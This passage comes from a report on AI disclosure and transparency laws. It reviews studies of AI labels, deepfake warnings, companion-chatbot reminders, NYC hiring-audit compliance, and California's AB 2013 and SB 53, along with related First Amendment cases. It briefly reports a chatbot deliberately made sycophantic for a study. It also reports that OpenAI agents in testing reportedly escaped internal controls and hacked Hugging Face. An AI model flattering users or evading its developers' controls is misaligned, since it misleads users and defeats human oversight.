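Disclosure also harms people who used AI in their own work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this with tasks ranging from writing messages to analysing data and making art, and the people disclosing their AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, those who disclosed it consistently lost trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

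Schilke and Reimann found a trust penalty whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary, even though a compulsory notice might seem less suspicious because everybody has to give it. The penalty was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* adds that nobody knows whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

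Some distrust may be sensible, but a bare notice that AI was used gives people no way to tell when it is warranted. A manager who checks every line of an AI-written report has to make the same disclosure as one who forwards it unread.

This loss of trust also gives companies a reason to hide their AI. Schilke and Reimann found that people who used AI were trusted even less when somebody else exposed it than when they disclosed it themselves. That should encourage honesty, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosing a chatbot would cost a company $1 million in sales, and being caught hiding it would cost $3 million. If the company thinks its chance of being caught is less than one in three, it expects to save money by keeping quiet. A fine would raise the expected cost of hiding the chatbot, but only in proportion to the chance of having to pay it.

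A company can also time the notice to suit itself. In the sales experiment, telling customers later in the call reduced the damage to sales. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act rules this out by requiring notice no later than the first interaction. Vague wording is harder to prevent. Meta, for example, replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info", which links to further details. Whatever Meta's reasons, a person scrolling past can't tell from the new label whether AI made the picture or only retouched it.

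A law that requires every company to disclose its chatbots removes one temptation to hide them. An honest company no longer loses customers to rivals that conceal their chatbots, though it may still lose customers to rivals that employ people.

### Labels on text

Labels may do less to protect readers from persuasive writing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others were told that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

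The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the increase was almost exactly the same with or without the AI label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, and the margin of error allows for the label to have reduced the effect by at most about 1.7 points. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed that AI had written the message. The label also made little difference to how accurate they considered the message or how willing they were to share it.

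The phrase "expert AI model" may have made the label more flattering than a legal notice would be. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions. The result is good evidence of how a label affects reasoned arguments on unfamiliar subjects, but weaker evidence of how it would affect personal stories or messages in a heated election.

Labels have had more effect on news. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. They assumed that AI had done all the work, though they didn't take the label to mean "false". One likely reason labels had less effect on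 the policy messages is that readers can judge an argument on its merits, while a headline gives them little to judge except its source.

A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike makes readers warier without making them better at telling the two apart. Disclosure may even make them worse at it. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which disclosing AI use made correct science posts seem less credible and incorrect ones more credible. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) discusses a study in which readers trusted articles less when a label attributed them to AI, even though they rated the articles as accurate and fair. The loss of trust was smaller when readers could also see the articles' sources.

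### Labels on pictures and video

Disclosure labels should work best on fake images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of belief. A label reading "Manipulated" had roughly twice the effect.

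In the second experiment, the strongest label stated both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people. It reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels that mentioned only AI did little to stop people from saying they would share or like the post. Before the strongest label can be applied, someone has to judge the image to be misleading, which a rule about how content was made doesn't require.

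Some fakes will always escape labelling, and people may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each user saw twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. The "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations, but seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations.

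That increase is only about a fifth as large as the direct effect, but unlabelled pictures can greatly outnumber labelled ones. If a website labelled one fake and missed ten, the label would lower the perceived authenticity of the labelled fake by about 0.09 on the study's scale from 0 to 1, and raise that of the other ten by about 0.02 each, or 0.2 in total. This assumes that the side effect is as strong for fakes as for real photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a clear increase only for real photographs, where more trust is a good thing, and had too few participants to establish whether the effect is as strong for fakes.

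Other studies are more concerning. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. The labels also reduced belief in political posts, even true ones. In a survey described in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who had seen labelled AI images were more likely to believe misleading claims paired with ordinary, human-made pictures.

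Even a blunt warning about a particular video may leave much of its influence intact. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake of a fictional local official who seemed to admit taking a bribe, and filmed a real version with an actor. In their second experiment, 275 Americans saw one of the videos and rated whether the official was guilty, from -3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

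| Warning before the video | Average rating after the deepfake | Average rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfake videos exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Another group saw a version in which background noise covered the confession, and their average was -0.29. Compared with that group, the specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect. But most participants still relied on the video, including people who believed the warning. The warnings also made the real confession less convincing, which would help an official who had really taken a bribe.

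These groups had only 34 to 48 people each. Because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that how the task was framed could explain some of the video's influence.

### When the chatbot behaves badly

The experiment closest to the epilepsy case tested whether a notice protects people from a chatbot that gives bad advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Earlier research had found that this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, makes people less willing to repair their relationships.

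One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group's banner gave the same warning and added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

The basic notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. But they left participants about as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The warnings may still have helped a little, since the margins of error include a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

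Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the banners changed that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users but doubt that it has influenced them personally.

The explicit warnings gave the company a small reason to care about flattery, because a developer loses money if users don't come back. If a law required that warning only for chatbots that had failed an independent test for flattery, a developer could remove it by fixing the chatbot, much as a restaurant can improve its hygiene grade by cleaning its kitchen. The notice "This chatbot is AI, not human", by contrast, has to stay on the screen however honest the chatbot becomes.

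### Repeated reminders

Lawmakers have tried to strengthen the basic notice by requiring chatbots to repeat it. In New York, companion chatbots must do so at least every three hours and add that the chatbot "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). California requires similar reminders for minors. The reminders are meant to make people less attached by keeping them aware that they are talking to an AI.

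In a 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could strengthen the attachment the reminder is meant to weaken. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because they believe that something that isn't human won't judge or tease them. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment.

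Reminders might also hurt people who have nobody else. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius warning that a reminder could make an isolated person "feel even more alone". The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, someone might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

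This is a reason to test reminders carefully, but it isn't evidence that they have caused such harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo draw on research about confiding and loneliness, not on an experiment with New York's reminders. They accept that reminders may be useful in some situations, and they want researchers to find out when chatbots should give them.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such chatbots, suggests that companies may need to give notices throughout, because a single notice may not prevent attachment. That would include notices during emotional exchanges, where Laestadius thinks they could do the most damage. The review suggests combining the notices with limits on how the chatbot interacts.

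Those limits look more promising than the reminders. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model to seek or avoid relationships with users. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions became more attached on every measure, including reliance on the AI and comfort sharing personal information. So a developer can influence attachment by changing how the chatbot behaves, whether or not the user needs reminding that it is software.

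JCOTS recommends requiring a permanent on-screen notice and a reminder to take a break every two hours, along with a default version of the chatbot that flatters less and doesn't imitate empathy. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, and that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing. Without such testing, a state could require a reminder every three hours and still not know which chatbots leave vulnerable users worse off.

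### Notices with reasons and a right to appeal

A notice about a decision can be much more useful than a label on a chatbot if it gives the person something to check. US credit law has required such notices since the 1970s. When a lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan or closing an account, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to specific reasons. The lender must either include them in the notice or explain how to get them. A lender can't give "you failed to reach a qualifying score" as a reason, because the applicant couldn't do anything with it.

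If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute anything inaccurate, and the agency then has to investigate, normally within 30 days.

Suppose a lender refuses someone a car loan. If the lender says only "We used AI to assess your application", the applicant has nothing to correct. But if it says "You missed several credit card payments", they can check whether that is true. The credit agency may have confused them with somebody of the same name, and their bank statements could prove it. The agency then has to judge the evidence, and a correction may get them the loan. A notice that gives the reason therefore helps to produce real oversight of that one decision.

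Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a deployer bases on most kinds of high-risk AI system, including those used in hiring, lending and welfare. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right may have little practical effect until December 2027, when the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

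Article 86 doesn't include a right to appeal. EU data protection law lets people contest some decisions and demand human review, but mainly when a computer made the decision without meaningful human involvement. So if a welfare officer rejects someone's claim on an AI system's advice, that person might get a clear explanation but still need another law to challenge the decision.

An explanation can also be wrong, because a lender with a complicated model may need extra software to estimate which factors counted most. The applicant can check whether they missed a payment, but not whether that was why the model turned them down.

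Few figures exist on how often people contest AI-assisted decisions. US health insurance offers a rough comparison, although humans make many of its decisions. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans mainly for older Americans, sometimes refuse to approve treatment in advance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people appealed 11.7% of these refusals in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

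Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed about 117 and won at least something in about 96. The other 883 stood without an appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so most of the 883 may have been correct. But if a quarter were wrong, about 220 people would have gone without treatment they should have had, more than twice as many as the appeals helped. An insurer can also reverse a refusal for one patient without changing whatever produced it.

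### What one person can see

Even someone who reads every notice and appeals every bad decision sees only their own dealings with the system. Suppose one chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 500 health questions, and another to 1 in 2,000. A person who asks 20 questions has a 96% chance of getting no dangerous answers from the first, compared with 99% from the second, so almost all users of either chatbot would see no sign that the first gives dangerous answers four times as often. The few who did get a dangerous answer might not recognise it.

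Some failures leave the person with nothing to notice. If a hospital's AI system fails to flag a patient who needs an urgent scan, it produces no alert or refusal letter. The patient may know that the hospital uses AI but not that it overlooked them.

Bias is just as hard to see from a single case. A lender might refuse women more often than men with the same finances and still give each woman it refuses an accurate reason, such as a short credit history. To find the pattern, someone has to compare thousands of applications from both groups, including the approved ones, which refusal letters don't cover. Advocacy groups could do this with the US mortgage data.

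## Do companies obey AI disclosure laws, and can anyone check what they say?

One rejected applicant can't tell whether a hiring tool is biased, so New York City requires employers to have the tool's results compared across applicants. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

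The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women for interviews. The rates are 20% and 12%, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to drop a tool with a ratio that low, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

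In theory, this disclosure is much closer to a restaurant hygiene grade than to a notice that says "I am an AI", because it reports a measured outcome in a standard form and someone other than the employer does the measuring.

### Employers that post nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these disclosures from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. If all 391 employers had been using tools the law covers, more than 95% would have been breaking it.

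But nobody outside the companies knows how many were using such tools. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score 30% weight and a recruiter's opinion 35% can fall outside the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its tool, and doesn't have to publish that decision.

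An employer with no audit on its careers page may therefore have no such software, may have it but give recruiters more weight, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because the missing audit doesn't show which explanation is true.

The same discretion may distort the audits that employers publish. Nearly all of those the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools really do pass, but an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, in which case the public sees only the good results.

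An authority with the power to demand records could tell whether a company that discloses nothing is breaking the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how well New York City had done this. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in the law's first two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

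Relying on complaints was always unlikely to work here, because candidates usually learn about the tool from the employer's notice. If an employer illegally sends no notice, candidates probably won't know they have anything to complain about. The fines are substantial, but an employer that expects nobody to check can ignore them. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones carry fines of $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use could cost an employer somewhere between $180,000 and $550,000.

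### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models is harder to count in this way, because the rules apply to developers all over the world. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for mentions of the Act on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, datasets and applications. They gathered every public project created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, and searched the projects' descriptions, discussions and records of changes for the Act's various names. Two people then classified each match by hand.

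About one in 3,000 project descriptions, known as cards, mentioned the Act (1,394 of more than 4.2 million), as did 41 of more than a million discussions.

About 81% of the cards that mentioned the AI Act made some claim about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. Some owners said that their project complied. Others said that European users were responsible for following the law, or pointed to the developer of a model they had built on. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that these statements are more about who is responsible for compliance than about how anyone achieves it. A link to the training-data summary would give readers something to check, which a statement like "This model complies with the AI Act" does not.

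A few owners argued that the Act didn't apply to them, and at least one had misread it. That owner said the model wasn't general-purpose because its training had used fewer than 10^23 operations, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidance and isn't in the Act's definition. Like the New York employers, these owners decided for themselves whether the law applied and had an interest in the answer, though their reasoning was public, so other people could see the mistake.

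The study found that only one project in 3,000 mentions the Act, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that neither a mention nor its absence proves whether a project complies. A developer could publish everything Article 53 requires without naming the Act. Many of the 4.2 million cards describe datasets or demonstration apps, which aren't general-purpose models, and the study left out private projects and text in languages other than English. To measure compliance, researchers would need to identify the developers who must provide the documents and read what each one has published.

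Studies of the documents themselves come closer to measuring compliance. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite research by Kapitsaki on 11,682 popular datasets, which found that only 3.47% of the cards described where the data came from and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Another team scored 100 model cards and found that they usually included technical details but lacked most of the safety information. These gaps limit what readers can learn, but they can't all be counted as violations, because many of the owners may have had no duty to provide the information.

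The discussions were a small test of whether outsiders would police the rules. Users alleged a violation in 15 of the 41. One person started ten of those, and everybody else started five, on a site with millions of projects. Other users reported the person who started ten for spam in three cases, and the projects' owners hid two of the discussions.

The Act led to one clear change in conduct. The owners of two old image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, said they had retired them partly to prepare for it. They did so before the rules applied, and nothing suggests that anyone had found problems with the models' behaviour.

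### What developers posted in California

Compliance is easier to check under California's AB 2013, because the best-known developers clearly fall under it. Since January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to post a summary of its training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the requirement covers models released since 2022, even those no longer in regular use.

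OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted disclosures. Shen and colleagues describe OpenAI's as short and high-level. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and AI-generated synthetic data. Google published a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI, from search to phones, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, posted a summary in broad categories while suing to block the law.

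So the big companies obeyed, at least by publishing a document. But an illustrator still can't find out whether Grok trained on their drawings. The summary may include a type of source and a collection period they can follow up, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, a mismatch between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose. They match each possible aim with the least information that would serve it. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their name or book needs a lookup service that answers yes or no, and no current law requires one. Someone who wants to judge whether the data represents the population fairly needs all of the data or a large random sample of it. A summary is enough only for simpler questions, such as whether the data includes any personal information.

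Part of the gap comes from how the bill passed. Supporters hoped it would help people choose products, reduce bias, deal with made-up answers, and protect privacy and copyright. Opponents said it would expose trade secrets and that its terms were vague. Legislators responded by requiring less information without narrowing the bill's aims. They changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a range.

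AB 2013 also assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no penalties of its own. The Attorney General can probably sue under California's general law against unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Private parties can sue under the same law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure. An author whose book a developer copied would have to show that the failure to disclose the copying caused the loss, which is much harder than showing that the copying itself did. An author who succeeded could win a court order or get money back, but not the penalty.

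Developers also know that a candid summary might give a copyright lawyer a head start, so a vague one can be the safer choice.

The third problem that Shen and colleagues identify is an impact gap, in which companies publish accurate information and nothing changes. Most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects may not find a good model trained any other way. A developer can also satisfy the law by listing thousands of sources in no useful order, or by writing "publicly available online content". Shen and colleagues think legislators should design disclosures for use by intermediaries such as journalists, academics and campaign groups.

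### Why a training-data claim is hard to check

Suppose a developer states that it trained its model only on licensed books, and a novelist who never gave a licence doesn't believe it. The novelist can use the finished model but can't see the training data.

If the model can't continue a passage from the novel, that proves very little about whether it was trained on the book, since models rarely repeat their training text word for word, even when experts try hard to extract it.

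If the model does reproduce the passage, the evidence is stronger but still not conclusive, because the passage may have appeared in a review or on a fan site that the developer copied. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models completed a passage word for word although it was not in their training data. The models had pieced it together from fragments and similar text.

A more sophisticated test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the novel's text with those it assigns to similar text that can't have been in its training data. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. But the difference can be small, and the novelist would need suitable text for comparison and access to the model's probabilities, which the developer may not provide. Researchers still struggle to determine reliably whether an enormous dataset included a single book.

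Even a reliable answer would settle the question for only one of the books covered by the developer's claim. To find an unlicensed book that the developer left out of its summary, someone has to think of testing for that book. Questioning the model can't establish whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the company paid the workers who labelled it what it says it did, because neither leaves a trace in the model. Shen and colleagues expect that regulators would have to rely on complaints from people who know the truth, such as the workers or the firms that sold the data.

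Authors can improve their chances by hiding a marker, which researchers call a canary, in their text before a developer collects it. Suppose the novelist hides a random six-digit number in the online edition. If the model later assigns that number a higher probability than any of the other 999,999 possibilities, this would happen by luck only one time in a million. The canary shows that the text got into the training data, but not whether it came from the novelist's own website or a pirated copy. It doesn't help with books that are already out, and a developer might find and delete it.

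The alternative is to look at the training data. A US court has allowed people suing OpenAI to inspect its training data, and an inspector with that access can find a book that the model would never reproduce. A simple text search could still miss a translation or a close paraphrase. Researchers are also working on cryptographic methods, in which a developer would commit to a dataset before training and later prove that it had used nothing else. Shen and colleagues treat these methods as a subject for more research and argue that legislators shouldn't demand unverifiable claims unless they also create a way to verify them.

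### A disclosure that anyone can test

By contrast, outsiders can check the free detection tool that California requires under its AI Transparency Act, SB 942. A journalist can see whether a company offers a tool, then test it by making an image with the company's own system, uploading it and seeing whether the tool reads the hidden label. They can then crop the image and try again. None of this requires the company's cooperation, and the journalist knows the right answer because they made the image.

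Compliance may still have been patchy at first. About two weeks after the law took effect, the trade publication Compliance Week ran an article headlined *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026). Outsiders can at least document a missing tool in an afternoon and report the breach to the Attorney General, but they can document only labelling.

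### Registers of government AI

Governments have tried disclosing their own use of AI, which should be easier because they can give orders to their departments. Britain has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that only 33 records were public by January 2025.

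As in New York, the missing records are hard to interpret. A department with no entry may have no relevant tool, may have an exemption, or may not have filled in the form. A citizen can't tell which, so they can't use the register to find out whether software helped decide their claim.

A 2020 executive order has required US federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed 23 agencies in a December 2023 report. Twenty of them had together reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of those twenty provided complete information, and the other fifteen submitted inventories with missing or inaccurate data.

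The American case is more encouraging in one respect, because the auditor could question officials and compare their answers with what they had filed. It could therefore identify which inventories were wrong and recommend corrections to each agency. No outside body has been able to check the California summaries in this way. Even a complete inventory, though, only lists systems and does not record how well they work.

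### Voluntary disclosure and required disclosure

Companies might disclose just as much without these laws, given how thin the required documents are. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a team led from Stanford University, gives some idea of what they disclose voluntarily. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, computing power, testing and the use of their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit information directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, reports that the average fell back to 40.

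Some of that fall occurred because the team had changed the index's questions and added companies. The range of scores is more informative, from 14 each for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and about what happened once people were using their models.

IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business. Companies at the bottom disclose little when they don't want to disclose more and nobody makes them. A ranking embarrasses only companies that care about their place in it, and some developers still disclosed very little more than two years after the first scores.

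California's law got disclosures from companies that the index couldn't influence. Even xAI posted a summary while arguing in court that it shouldn't have to. But companies disclosed only a little under the law, as vaguely as its wording allowed, while a few gave the index much more information. The December 2025 scores came just before AB 2013 took effect, so they can't show whether the law led to higher scores. The scores also don't measure whether the disclosures are true. A developer gets credit for answering a question, and the researchers usually have no more access to its records than the novelist has.

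A better mandate would require everyone to answer the detailed questions. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format, a single website for all submissions, and one agency that is clearly responsible and properly funded. In the United States, though, the Constitution may limit what disclosures a legislature can require.

### What an American government can make a company say

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a disclosure law's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge depend largely on which of three tests a judge applies.

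| Test | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law can survive |
| The *Zauderer* test, for some required commercial disclosures | The statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

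Courts used to apply the most lenient test to most laws that required businesses to disclose facts. That changed after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required disclosures from centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. The Court said that abortion was anything but an "uncontroversial" subject, and companies have argued ever since that the disclosures required of them are controversial too.

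Companies that challenge disclosure laws in court have often won. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a law that made online services report the risks their products pose to children, because this required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. Courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger. But the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose people to more radiation than federal guidelines recommend.

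According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, judges in these cases seem more comfortable with disclosures that only explain how a product works than with ones that make a company suggest its product is harmful, although no court has adopted this distinction as a rule. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid judgements.

xAI's case will test this for AI. The company sued in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 forces it to speak, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bernal thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, but applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one. It was too early, Bernal found, to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

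xAI appealed and wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, told the court that the law covers "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Some defenders of free speech have taken the state's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about the case, describes its brief to the court, which argues that the public needs to know more about these systems and that developers control nearly all the information.

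The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, since Bernal has paused the rest of the case. Developers must keep posting their summaries in the meantime.

The case shows why such a law is hard to draft. xAI argues, in part, that AB 2013 doesn't make clear how the summaries would help consumers. Shen and colleagues, who support better transparency, make a similar criticism. Under the intermediate test, a requirement for summaries too vague to be useful may fail because it doesn't advance the state's purpose. But if legislators required enough detail to make the summaries useful, developers would have a stronger argument that the law goes further than necessary and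 exposes trade secrets.

A ruling on climate disclosure suggests which AI disclosures the First Amendment might let states require. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered two California climate disclosure laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that two other requirements probably violated the First Amendment: to report emissions by suppliers, customers and others outside the company's control, and to publish a report on the financial risks that climate change poses to the business.

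A developer can measure how often its own product gives dangerous answers to a fixed set of medical questions, so disclosing that rate looks more like reporting a company's own emissions than like writing a risk report. If courts agree, the disclosures most useful for oversight might also be fairly safe from challenge, provided that legislators specify the test rather than ask for a general account of danger. Much current AI law asks for something closer to a general account. California's SB 53, for example, makes developers explain how they assess and reduce serious risks. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could bring down other transparency laws, including ones already in force.

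## Have incident-reporting laws brought misbehaving AI systems to light?

In July 2026, OpenAI voluntarily announced that AI agents it was testing had got past its internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers of frontier models to report certain dangerous events to the state. But the state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

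No SB 53 report is publicly known so far to have brought a misbehaving AI system to light. The reports are confidential, so there may be cases that nobody outside the government knows about.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the figure that automatically puts a model in the EU's "systemic risk" category. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

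A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. The company chooses most of its own rules but must follow them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security if it describes what kind of information it removed and keeps the original for five years.

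Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which normally deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

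The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't notice an incident hasn't missed the deadline. Members of the public can report incidents too. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. OES can pass them to other parts of the government, and from January 2027 it must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports OES has received, if any.

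Confidential reports can still allow oversight, as tax returns do, but SB 53 gives OES much less power than a tax office has. The law requires OES to review the reports but doesn't authorize it to inspect a developer's records, test a model or order a change.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

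An earlier version of California's AI safety bill would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, and the final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the tech industry weakened the bill. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

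### What counts as an incident

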